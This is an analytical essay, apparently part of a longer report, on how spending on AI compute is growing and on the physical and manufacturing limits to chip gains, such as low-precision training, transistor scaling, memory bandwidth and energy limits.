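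Lohn and Musser extended the old trend again in January 2022, using Google's rental prices for TPUs. They wrote that the trend had continued more or less without interruption up to GPT-3, although by their own figures GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the computing it predicted. Their trend line is also about 50 times lower than one that starts at AlphaGo Zero, so their dates are later than Carey's.

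They projected that the largest model would cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion) by May 2023 and more than US GDP by June 2026. If price-performance doubled every four years, the second date would move only to November 2026, and if it doubled every two years, only to May 2027. They concluded that the trend would have to break within two to three years if it hadn't already, and it had in fact broken around 2018.

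Later forecasts started from slower growth. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* started from Sevilla and colleagues' six-month doubling time and examined when growth would fall back to the pace of Moore's law. Epoch AI expected compute to take more than 20 months to double once budgets grew no faster than the economy. For example, if the economy grows 3% a year and price-performance doubles every two years, compute doubles every 22 months.

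The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, was more optimistic about what companies could pay. CNAS (2024) estimated that effective compute could reach about a million times the amount used for GPT-4 with private money alone and no fundamental breakthrough in chips. That increase, about 20 doublings, would take a little over five years from GPT-4, until about mid-2028, if training compute grows fivefold a year and better methods halve the compute needed every eight months. The forecast depends on spending, and it is too early to tell whether it will prove right.

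### How much companies are spending

Total spending has passed both of Carey's ceilings, even though the trend he was studying did not hold. Fitzgerald (2026) reports in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together made more than $210 billion of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. That is more than Carey thought the US government could spend on one AI experiment. The companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, and they have told investors that 2027 will be higher. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely.

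In May, Epoch AI estimated that worldwide investment in AI chips and data centers would approach a rate of $1 trillion a year during 2026. That is about 3% of US GDP, three times the share that Carey used based on the Manhattan Project.

However, this money pays for whole fleets of chips rather than a single training run. Training Grok 4 cost about $500 million, less than a thousandth of what the four companies plan to invest in 2026. OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, more than twice Carey's private ceiling, but that covers all its work.

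The totals are also only a rough measure of AI spending, because they include other things. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter, and much of the rest presumably went to its shops and deliveries. The totals can also miss some AI spending, because companies lease some data centers that other investors pay for. Meta has agreed to put up only 20% of the $41 billion cost of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, and will pay rent on them from 2028 and 2029.

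The price of a single large cluster is closer to what Carey had in mind. Epoch AI finds that hardware costs for the leading AI supercomputers have grown 1.9-fold a year since 2019. The most expensive one in June 2025, xAI's Colossus, contained over $7 billion of hardware. At that growth rate, the most expensive cluster would reach $20 billion in early 2027 and $200 billion in 2030. In Carey's model, costs grew five- to eightfold a year. Even this comparison overstates what a modern training run costs, because a cluster lasts for years and one run uses up only part of its value.

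### Longer lead times

Epoch AI has argued that spending on computing will soon grow more slowly because larger projects take longer. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once, since they don't know what it would earn. They are more likely to expand perhaps tenfold, sell the resulting products, and then decide whether to continue. Each round has to wait for the hardware:

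| Main constraint | Investment in computing | Typical wait (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Renting GPUs | Under $30 million | About 0 |
| Buying GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data center or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

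From these figures, Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold expansion adds about a year to the wait. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing in mid-2025, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer waits to delay it until around 2035. Adding only one year per tenfold step would delay it to about 2032, so the 2035 forecast depends on delays accumulating from one round to the next. The size of the delay is uncertain. At one point Epoch AI appears to treat eight months per step as its main estimate, and it considers four months plausible.

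The forecast assumes no improvement in price-performance. It treats cost as roughly proportional to compute, so a thousand times as much computing costs at least a thousand times as much money. But if price-performance doubled every two years, each dollar would buy 32 times as much computing in 2035 as in 2025. Even if spending slows as Epoch AI expects, the computing it buys would then grow considerably faster than the spending.

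So far, spending has sped up. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025. Buyers have also been less cautious than the argument assumes. At the end of September, Google had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, long before it could know what most of that capacity would earn. Some projects also take much less time than usual. xAI built the first part of Colossus in 122 days. But Microsoft cut its spending plans for the year by $5 billion because suppliers were late in delivering capacity, the kind of delay Epoch AI described.

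Electricity could cause longer delays. OpenAI's data centers had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. The company has forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, it must add about ten gigawatts in two years. Epoch AI looked at US power plants of up to one gigawatt and found that they took two to six years to build, and OpenAI would need the capacity of ten of the largest. More efficient chips help. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year while its electrical capacity roughly tripled each year.

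### Demand, supply and the share of the largest developers

Two analyses that Epoch AI published in May 2026 identify different limits on growth. One is the share of the world's AI computing that a few developers can take. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used 15% to 20% of the AI computing in operation at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their computing every year while the world's total triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and exceed 80% in five.

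After that, they can grow only as fast as the world's supply. Epoch AI assumes that chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year. For that supply to quadruple each year, total investment would have to roughly triple each year (4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1). From $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $29 trillion in 2030, over a quarter of the world's current yearly output. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. Even without that speedup, it doesn't expect progress to stop, because steady investment would keep adding chips for years and each generation would be better than the last.

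The other analysis, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), compares the supply of computing for running models with demand. For supply, it estimates how many tokens per second the Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce with Kimi K2.6, a large open model. Each step in running the model takes as long as the slower of doing the arithmetic and moving the data. Epoch AI adjusted the estimate to match 111 tests, in which chips reached about 65% of their theoretical arithmetic speed and 30% of their memory bandwidth.

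The number of tokens the chips could produce depends on how much text the model has to read. They could produce 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million with 128,000, which is common when an AI agent works on a large program. Epoch AI expects supply to grow 3.4-fold a year in both cases.

Demand seems to be growing about tenfold a year, judging by the tokens that Google and other providers process. Epoch AI estimates that if all the software engineers who use AI daily used it as heavily as those at Meta or Apple, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. At the lower figure, the chips could for now meet the engineers' demand for the longest requests, but growth at these rates would exhaust the surplus in about ten months. At the higher figure, demand would already be eight times the supply.

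These are rough proxies, because token counts combine small models with large ones, and better software can let a small model do work that used to need a large one. If demand outruns supply, Epoch AI expects large models to become more expensive and ordinary users to switch to smaller ones.

The shortage has since affected the price of computing more clearly than the price of AI services. GPU rents rose sharply in 2026. But Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that lower prices for new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Competition may have kept Anthropic from passing on its costs.

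The forecasts make different assumptions about price-performance:

| Forecast | Assumed gain in price-performance | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Carey, 2018 | Tenfold every 4 to 12 years | 1.2–3.6 |
| Lohn and Musser, 2022 | None, slow or fast | None, 4 or 2 |
| Epoch AI on lead times | None | None |
| Epoch AI on developers' share, 2026 | 30% a year | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI on token supply, 2026 | Not separate from growth in the number of chips | – |

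The assumed rate of chip improvement changes the dates for the largest budgets only modestly. Suppose computing has to quadruple every year, starting from $1 trillion of investment in 2027. If chips stopped getting cheaper, yearly spending would reach $100 trillion, about the world's yearly output, in 3.3 years. It would take 4.1 years if computing per dollar rose 30% a year, and 4.7 years at the 49% that Epoch AI measured since 2023. Spending would therefore reach that level about a year sooner if chips stopped improving. The effect would be much larger once budgets grew more slowly, because better chips would then supply most of the remaining growth in computing.

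### Who can pay

The four large cloud companies are using up the cash that has funded their growth. By Fitzgerald's count, their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital investment, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion a year later. It was negative for Amazon, Google and Meta in the third quarter of 2026. Raising investment from about $730 billion in 2026 to $1 trillion in 2027 would take another $270 billion, more than four times the latest year's free cash flow. The companies would have to earn much more from their existing businesses, borrow, or find partners to share the cost.

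AI developers' revenue is the other possible source. Anthropic's was $17 billion in the third quarter, 12 times as much as a year earlier. But its quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It attributes the loss mainly to computing bought on short contracts, which costs much more than capacity under its multi-year deals. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts the cost of this short-term computing at $5 billion, ten times what Epoch AI estimates xAI spent on training Grok 4. A $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations also contributed to the loss. Excluding that charge and stock-based pay, Anthropic made a profit.

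Anthropic plans to replace the expensive short-term capacity with its own long-term infrastructure. Its spending commitments total $895 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, and six times the $147 billion it had in cash, short-term investments and available credit. The plan therefore depends on further rapid growth in sales. At 47% a quarter, revenue would grow 4.6-fold in a year, while Epoch AI expects the supply of computing for running models to grow 3.4-fold.

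## Physical and manufacturing limits on further gains

Budgets and shortages limit how many chips a developer can buy, but engineering and physics limit how much better each chip can become. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, divided the past gains by source. Dally is Nvidia's chief scientist, and he compared the company's K20X GPU of 2012 with the B200 of 2024, which has about 5,000 times the peak speed for running networks:

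| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 32 | 5.0 |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic at once | 12.5 | 3.6 |
| Better fabrication | 3 | 1.6 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 1.0 |
| Twice the chip area | 2 | 1.0 |
| Together | 4,800 | 12.2 |

A similar breakdown in NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023) stops at the H100, with a total factor of about 1,000. Comparing the two breakdowns shows how the B200 gained a further factor of five. Four-bit numbers doubled the total, a second piece of silicon doubled it again, and better fabrication raised it by a factor of only 1.2.

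### Shorter numbers

Nvidia gained five doublings of speed by halving the length of the numbers its chips use three times, from 32 bits to 4, because halving the length of the numbers more than halves the size of the circuit that multiplies them. At the same rate, the last two halvings, from 4 bits to 1, would give about 3.3 more doublings, if networks could still learn with single-bit numbers.

A 4-bit number can have at most 16 values. In Nvidia's format they are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with plus and minus signs. Networks need a much wider range, so each block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, which raises the storage to 4.5 bits per number. If the largest number in a block is 0.12, the factor is 0.02, and 0.12 is stored as 6. A value of 0.045 becomes 2.25, which must be rounded to 2 or 3. Always rounding to the nearest value would bias the small corrections that training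 depends on. For those corrections, the chip rounds 2.25 to 2 three times out of four and to 3 otherwise, which gives the right average.

Nvidia and its research partners have trained several language models this way:

| Source | Weights | Training text (tokens) | Extra loss from 4-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) | 12 billion | 10 trillion | Under 1% for most of the run, about 1.5% at the end |
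| NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) | 550 billion, 55 billion used per token | 20 trillion | Under 0.4% on average |
| Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* | 8 billion | 1 trillion | Under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion, 3 billion used per token | 1 trillion | Under 0.81% |

The first comparison is with 8-bit training and the others are with 16-bit. The 12-billion-weight model trained at 4 bits scored 62.58% on a broad knowledge test, against 62.62% for the version trained at 8 bits. The 4-bit model did worse on programming (56.7% against 59.5%), but Nvidia suspects the difference is noise. Nvidia had no 16-bit version of Nemotron 3 Ultra to compare against, so at three points in the run it switched a copy of the model to 16 bits and trained it for another 74 billion tokens. The copies had already done most of their learning at 4 bits,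 so the test may miss some of the harm from 4-bit training.

None of these models used 4-bit numbers throughout. Nvidia kept about 15% of the layers, mostly the last ones, at higher precision. When Agrusa and colleagues used 4 bits in every layer of the 8-billion-weight model, training broke down after about 300 billion tokens. They also warn that short tests are misleading, because the ranking of methods kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens.

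The exceptions take away much of the extra speed. On a GB200, 4-bit arithmetic runs four times as fast as 16-bit. If 85% of the work runs at that speed and the rest stays at 16 bits, training speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 4) ≈ 2.8

Training entirely at 8 bits would already be twice as fast as training at 16, so going from 8 bits to 4 multiplies the speed by 1.4 instead of 2. On a GB300, where 4-bit arithmetic is six times as fast as 16-bit, the factor is 1.7.

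Very large runs may gain even less. Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, fitted this formula to the results of 375 combinations of model size, training text and precision:

loss = [A(rN)⁻ᵃ + B(sD)⁻ᵇ]ᶜ + ε₁ + ε₂ + E

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of text, and E is the loss that no model can avoid. Short numbers make a model behave as if it had fewer weights (rN) and less text (sD), and a developer can compensate by adding more of both. But ε₁, the error from running the network, and ε₂, the error from computing the corrections, remain at any scale.

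An example with a single weight shows how such an error can arise. Suppose the ideal weight is ¼, the loss is the squared distance from it, and the chip can use only whole numbers. The best choice is 0, with a loss of 1/16. Training keeps a precise copy of the weight and rounds it before each use. While the rounded weight is 0, each correction raises the precise copy. When the copy reaches ½, the rounded weight becomes 1, and a correction three times as large lowers the copy again. The rounded weight is therefore 1 in a quarter of the steps, and the average loss is 3/16, three times the minimum. Longer training or smaller steps would not reduce this average.

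Kim and colleagues conclude that the best precision rises with the computing budget. But their models had at most 0.9 billion weights, and Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 600 times as many, had a smaller loss gap than the smaller models did. Training it took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 1/76 of Grok 4's total, so 4-bit training has been shown to work at a large scale, but not at the scale of the largest training runs.

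Below 4 bits, the experiments are much smaller. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) summarizes several of them. Researchers have trained models with up to 3.9 billion weights in which each weight is −1, 0 or 1. Another group compared weights of 1 to 4 bits in models with up to 8 billion weights and got better results by spending about 90% of the training budget at full precision before switching. This reduces the computation needed to run the finished model, but it can save at most about a tenth of the computation needed for training. *TernaryLM* (2026) describes a model with 132 million weights trained on simple synthetic stories, and leaves larger models to future work.

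### Specialization and the accelerator wall

In 2019, Fuchs and Wentzlaff, in *The Accelerator Wall*, argued that specialization must run out because there are only so many ways to arrange a calculation on a fixed number of transistors. To measure how much of a chip's improvement came from its design, they calculated:

specialization return = total gain ÷ gain expected from the transistors

The expected gain comes from a model built from the data sheets of 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. The model uses a chip's fabrication process, area, clock speed and power limit to predict how much more work the chip should do than an older one. A return of 1 means the chip's designers used their transistors no better than the older chip's designers did.

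| Type of chip | Total gain in speed | Specialization return |
|---|---|---|
| Video decoders | 64× | Below 1 for the fastest |
| GPUs running games | 13–16× | 1.0–1.6 |
| Rewirable chips running image-recognition networks | 9–24× | Up to 6 |
| Bitcoin miners (speed per unit of area) | Almost 600× | About 2 |

Bitcoin miners show the pattern most clearly. The weakest dedicated chip was roughly 1,000 times as fast for its area as an ordinary CPU, and the best was about 600,000 times as fast. Nearly all of that later 600-fold gain came from better transistors. Fuchs and Wentzlaff call the move to a new kind of chip a "non-recurring boost", much as Babcock had called the TPU a one-time gain. Neural networks were the exception because their return from specialized chips was still rising, but Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected it to level off as the field matured.

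They then projected how far each type could go, assuming that transistors would stop shrinking at the 5-nanometer process. For neural networks, they expected speed to rise only another 2.1- to 3.4-fold, to between 3 and 4.6 trillion operations per second. Google's first TPU had already run an AlphaGo network at 86 trillion operations per second in 2015, with much older 28-nanometer transistors. The projection was so low because it covered only field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that users can rewire after manufacture, and this flexibility makes them slower. It therefore failed as a forecast for AI chips in general, but the reason it failed fits the theory, because the TPU was a new kind of chip.

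The evidence from later generations of dedicated chips is mixed. Google's Trillium doubled the peak speed of its predecessor with about the same chip area and the same manufacturing process, a specialization return of roughly 2. At 16 bits, each of the B200's two dies is only 14% faster than an H100, a return of at most about 1.1.

Chip designers have nearly exhausted the gains from reducing instruction overhead. Dally estimates that a GPU uses about 30 picojoules to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect its inputs. A simple 16-bit multiply-and-add takes only 1.5 picojoules, so the overhead used 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. A Tensor Core instruction does so much arithmetic at once that the overhead falls to 22% of the arithmetic energy, or 16% with 8-bit integers. Removing all the remaining overhead would cut the energy of these instructions by 18% at most.

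### Smaller transistors

For decades, smaller transistors also used proportionally less power, a pattern called Dennard scaling. The power a transistor uses is roughly

power = capacitance × voltage² × clock speed

If every dimension shrinks by a factor of 1.4, capacitance and voltage fall by the same factor, and the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. Each transistor then uses half as much power, and twice as many fit in the same area, so the chip does 2.8 times as much work on the same power.

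Voltage stopped falling in step with transistor size in the mid-2000s, because at lower voltages transistors leak too much current when they are off. Chips now run at about 0.7 volts, and *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites an industry roadmap that projects a drop to only 0.6. With no other changes, that would cut the energy per switch by 27%, so a chip with twice as many transistors at the same clock speed would need about 47% more power. The number of operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years until 2000 and every 2.7 years after that.

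In Fuchs and Wentzlaff's model, an 800-square-millimeter chip with 5-nanometer transistors could do about 1,000 times as much work as a small 45-nanometer chip if power were unlimited, but only about 300 times as much if it were limited to 800 watts. Nvidia has partly avoided this limit by letting its chips draw more power.

Density is also close to leveling off, at least for flat chips. According to the same roadmap, the spacing between transistor gates will shrink from 48 nanometers in the 3-nanometer process to 38 nanometers by 2037. (The names of processes no longer describe a length on the chip.) If the other dimension shrank equally, density would rise by a factor of only 1.6 in about 15 years.

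Each new process also costs more. A leading factory cost up to $20 billion in 2021, and a finished wafer, the disc of silicon from which chips are cut, cost about $20,000. But silicon is a small part of the price of an accelerator. About 60 chips the size of an H100 fit on a wafer, or about $330 each before discarding faulty ones, while the H100 sold for $30,000. Even doubling the wafer price would add little to the cost of AI computing unless chipmakers applied their usual markup to the increase.

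### Two dies in one package

Chipmakers print circuits by projecting light through a mask onto one patch of the wafer at a time. The patch is a little over 800 square millimeters, which limits the size of a die, the single piece of silicon that makes up an ordinary chip. Nvidia's A100 die measured 826 square millimeters and its H100 die 814, so the company had no room to make them bigger.

Nvidia's B200 joins two maximum-size dies in one package with a link that carries 10 trillion bytes per second, and software treats them as a single GPU. This can double the speed per GPU without making computing any cheaper. If a one-die GPU cost $8,000 to make, a version with two dies and twice the memory would cost $16,000, plus perhaps $1,000 for joining the dies. It would be twice as fast, but each dollar of manufacturing cost would buy 6% less speed.

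Actual prices are close to this example. The B200 is 2.3 times as fast as the H100 at 16 bits, and in September 2026 it rented for 2.1 times as much. A two-die GPU can still save money elsewhere, since a large job needs fewer GPUs and sends less data over the slower network between them.

Splitting a chip into smaller dies can also reduce waste because, as Del Sozzo and colleagues point out, a flaw in a small die ruins less silicon. Nvidia gave up that advantage by using two of the largest dies possible. It had sold two-die products before, including the K80 card that Google compared with its first TPU, but those dies had only a slow connection and worked as separate GPUs.

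### Waiting for data

Each step of a calculation takes as long as the slower of its arithmetic and its data transfer. Suppose that a step needs 8 milliseconds of arithmetic and 4 milliseconds of data transfer, and that each new generation makes arithmetic four times as fast and memory twice as fast:

| Generation | Arithmetic (ms) | Data transfer (ms) | Step takes (ms) | Gain over the last generation | Arithmetic circuits idle |
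|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 4 | 8 | – | 0% |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4× | 0% |
| Third | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2× | 50% |
| Fourth | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2× | 75% |

From the third generation on, the program speeds up only as much as the memory does, although the specification sheet still lists a fourfold gain.

Between the second and seventh generations of Google's TPU, peak 16-bit speed rose 50-fold, from 46 to 2,300 trillion operations per second, while memory bandwidth rose only 12-fold. To run at full speed, the seventh generation has to do 312 operations for every byte it fetches from memory, up from 77 for the second.

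Moving data also takes most of the energy. According to Ho and colleagues, fetching one 16-bit number from main memory uses as much energy as 530 operations on such numbers. Dally, Turakhia and Han note in *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* that memory typically accounts for most of an accelerator's area and power.

Main memory is hard to shrink because it stores each bit as electric charge, and each cell must hold enough charge for the chip to read it reliably. Engineers who make the cells narrower therefore also have to make them taller, and the tallest are approaching 100 times their width. The memory on the processor is shrinking more slowly than the logic circuits around it.

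Shorter numbers have reduced the amount of data that accelerators must store and move, since a 4-bit number takes half as many bytes as an 8-bit one. When numbers can't get any shorter, accelerators will stop gaining from further reductions in data as well as from faster arithmetic.

### The minimum energy of an operation

Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient conventional chips could ever become. They counted the energy needed to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them:

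energy per operation = switches × energy per switch + wires × length × capacitance per meter × voltage²

| Quantity | Assumed range at the limit |
|---|---|
| Transistors switched per 4-bit operation | 30–3,000 |
| Energy per switch (joules) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ – 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Wires charged per operation | 30–3,000 |
| Average wire length (nanometers) | 12.5–190 |
| Capacitance per meter of wire (farads) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ – 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
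| Voltage | 0.1–0.6 |

The estimate of energy per switch starts from Landauer's principle, by which erasing one bit releases at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Reliable storage probably takes 10 to 100 times as much energy. The low estimate of the number of switches is based on a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch at any one time. The high estimate allows for control circuits and a larger share of transistors switching at once.

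Drawing random values from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. Ho and colleagues divided this by 16 to get a figure for 16-bit operations, assuming that a multiplier's energy grows with the square of the number of bits. A chip at that limit would be 207 times as efficient as the H100, a gain of 7.7 doublings. At one doubling every 2.7 years, conventional chips would reach the limit in the early 2040s.

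One standard deviation in either direction is a factor of five, which puts the remaining gain between about 40-fold and 1,000-fold. A real chip would probably stop well short of the limit, because the calculation includes only the wires in the arithmetic unit and leaves out the long trips to memory that use much of the energy today. The limit doesn't apply to chips that work differently, for example by computing with light or by recovering the energy of each switching operation.

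The price of electricity also limits how cheap computing can get. Ho and colleagues calculate that running a $30,000 H100 for five years takes about $3,000 of electricity, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chip were free but no more efficient, a dollar would buy only 11 times as much computing, or 3.5 doublings. Any further gain would require more efficient chips or cheaper power.

### The case for more progress

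In late 2021, an essayist on the forum LessWrong argued that people had been predicting the end of Moore's law for decades and had been wrong each time. Transistor density had risen more than 30-million-fold in 50 years, with little sign of slowing. Around 2000, engineers were already joking about how regularly people made these predictions, and density had risen about 300-fold since. This record was a reason to ask for better evidence than another list of obstacles, but the essayist did not claim that the trend would last, and gave Dennard scaling as an example of a trend that ended abruptly.

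The essay's second argument was that there was still physical room for improvement. Even the transistors expected for 2028 would each cover an area about 120 atoms on a side. A block of 100 stacked layers, 30 millimeters square and 4 millimeters thick, could hold 100 trillion of them, and manufacturers were already selling flash memory with 144 layers. The essayist also thought that a government or a very rich person could pay for far larger computers than existed at the time.

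The last point has held up best, as later spending shows. The argument about room is correct but gives little indication of how fast chips will improve, since nobody has built processors with 100 layers of logic and the essayist set no date for them. The H100 has about 98 million transistors per square millimeter, a tenth of the density the essayist expected for 2028.

One commenter made a forecast that is possible to check. For ordinary GPUs and TPUs, he gave a 65% chance of about ten times as many operations per joule by 2028, and a 10% chance of a hundred times as many. The essayist was more pessimistic, replying that even a straight extrapolation of transistor density would fall slightly short of ten. The leading GPU at the time was the A100, and the table compares it with the B300 of 2025, using each chip's peak speed and rated power (400 and 1,100 watts):

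| Numbers used | A100 (trillion operations per joule) | B300 (trillion operations per joule) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit on both | 0.78 | 2.0 | 2.6× |
| 8-bit on both | 1.6 | 4.1 | 2.6× |
| 4-bit on both | 3.1 | 12.7 | 4.1× |
| 16-bit on the A100, 4-bit on the B300 | 0.78 | 12.7 | 16× |

The tenfold gain has therefore already happened if gains from lower-precision arithmetic count. The commenter probably meant to include them, because he later explained that he expected a factor of two from fabrication and five from better circuits for low-precision arithmetic. At equal precision, Nvidia would need another 2.5- to 4-fold gain by 2028 to reach tenfold, much faster than its recent progress. A hundredfold gain looks out of reach because it would take another factor of six even on the most generous count.

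The two also disagreed about whether power already limited GPUs. The commenter thought that extra transistors would help little unless each one used less energy. The essayist replied that GPUs run well past their most efficient speed, so a chip with more transistors could run more slowly and still do more work.

Dally reports that a small Nvidia test chip performed 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule at 0.46 volts, 7.5 times the B300's rated figure, although half of the numbers in one of its inputs were zeros. Its clock speed ranged from 152 to 1,760 megahertz depending on the voltage. If the clock is slowest at the lowest voltage, matching the chip's output at top speed would take nearly 12 times as much silicon. Slower chips could save a great deal of electricity, but they make sense only where silicon is cheap compared with power, and at present it is relatively expensive.

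Dally expects another tenfold gain in hardware efficiency from skipping more zeros, using better number formats and moving less data. That would be 3.3 doublings, about a quarter of the number he counted over the previous 12 years.

### New technologies

High-bandwidth memory, which is made by stacking memory chips, already delivers about 15 times as much data per channel as ordinary memory modules and uses a quarter of the power per access. It does not respond any faster, so programs still have to request data well in advance. Stacking processors is harder because heat cannot easily escape from the inner layers.

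With its fourth TPU generation, Google introduced optical links to help connect chips, and the largest group of TPUs that could work as one machine grew from 1,024 to 4,096. Better links make larger training runs possible, but they don't make the arithmetic on each chip more efficient.

Computing in memory would do the arithmetic where the numbers are stored and avoid most of the energy used to move them. It is one of the approaches that Ho and colleagues' limit does not cover. The accelerators that train large models still keep their main memory separate from their arithmetic units.

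It is hard to isolate how much AI-assisted design contributes, because no company builds the same chip twice, once with AI and once without. Fuchs and Wentzlaff's measure can be used to test this indirectly, since if AI finds better designs, the specialization return should rise between chips with the same process, area and power. Trillium's doubling is the kind of result that could be evidence of this, but it came from larger multiplying grids, which the first TPU already had.
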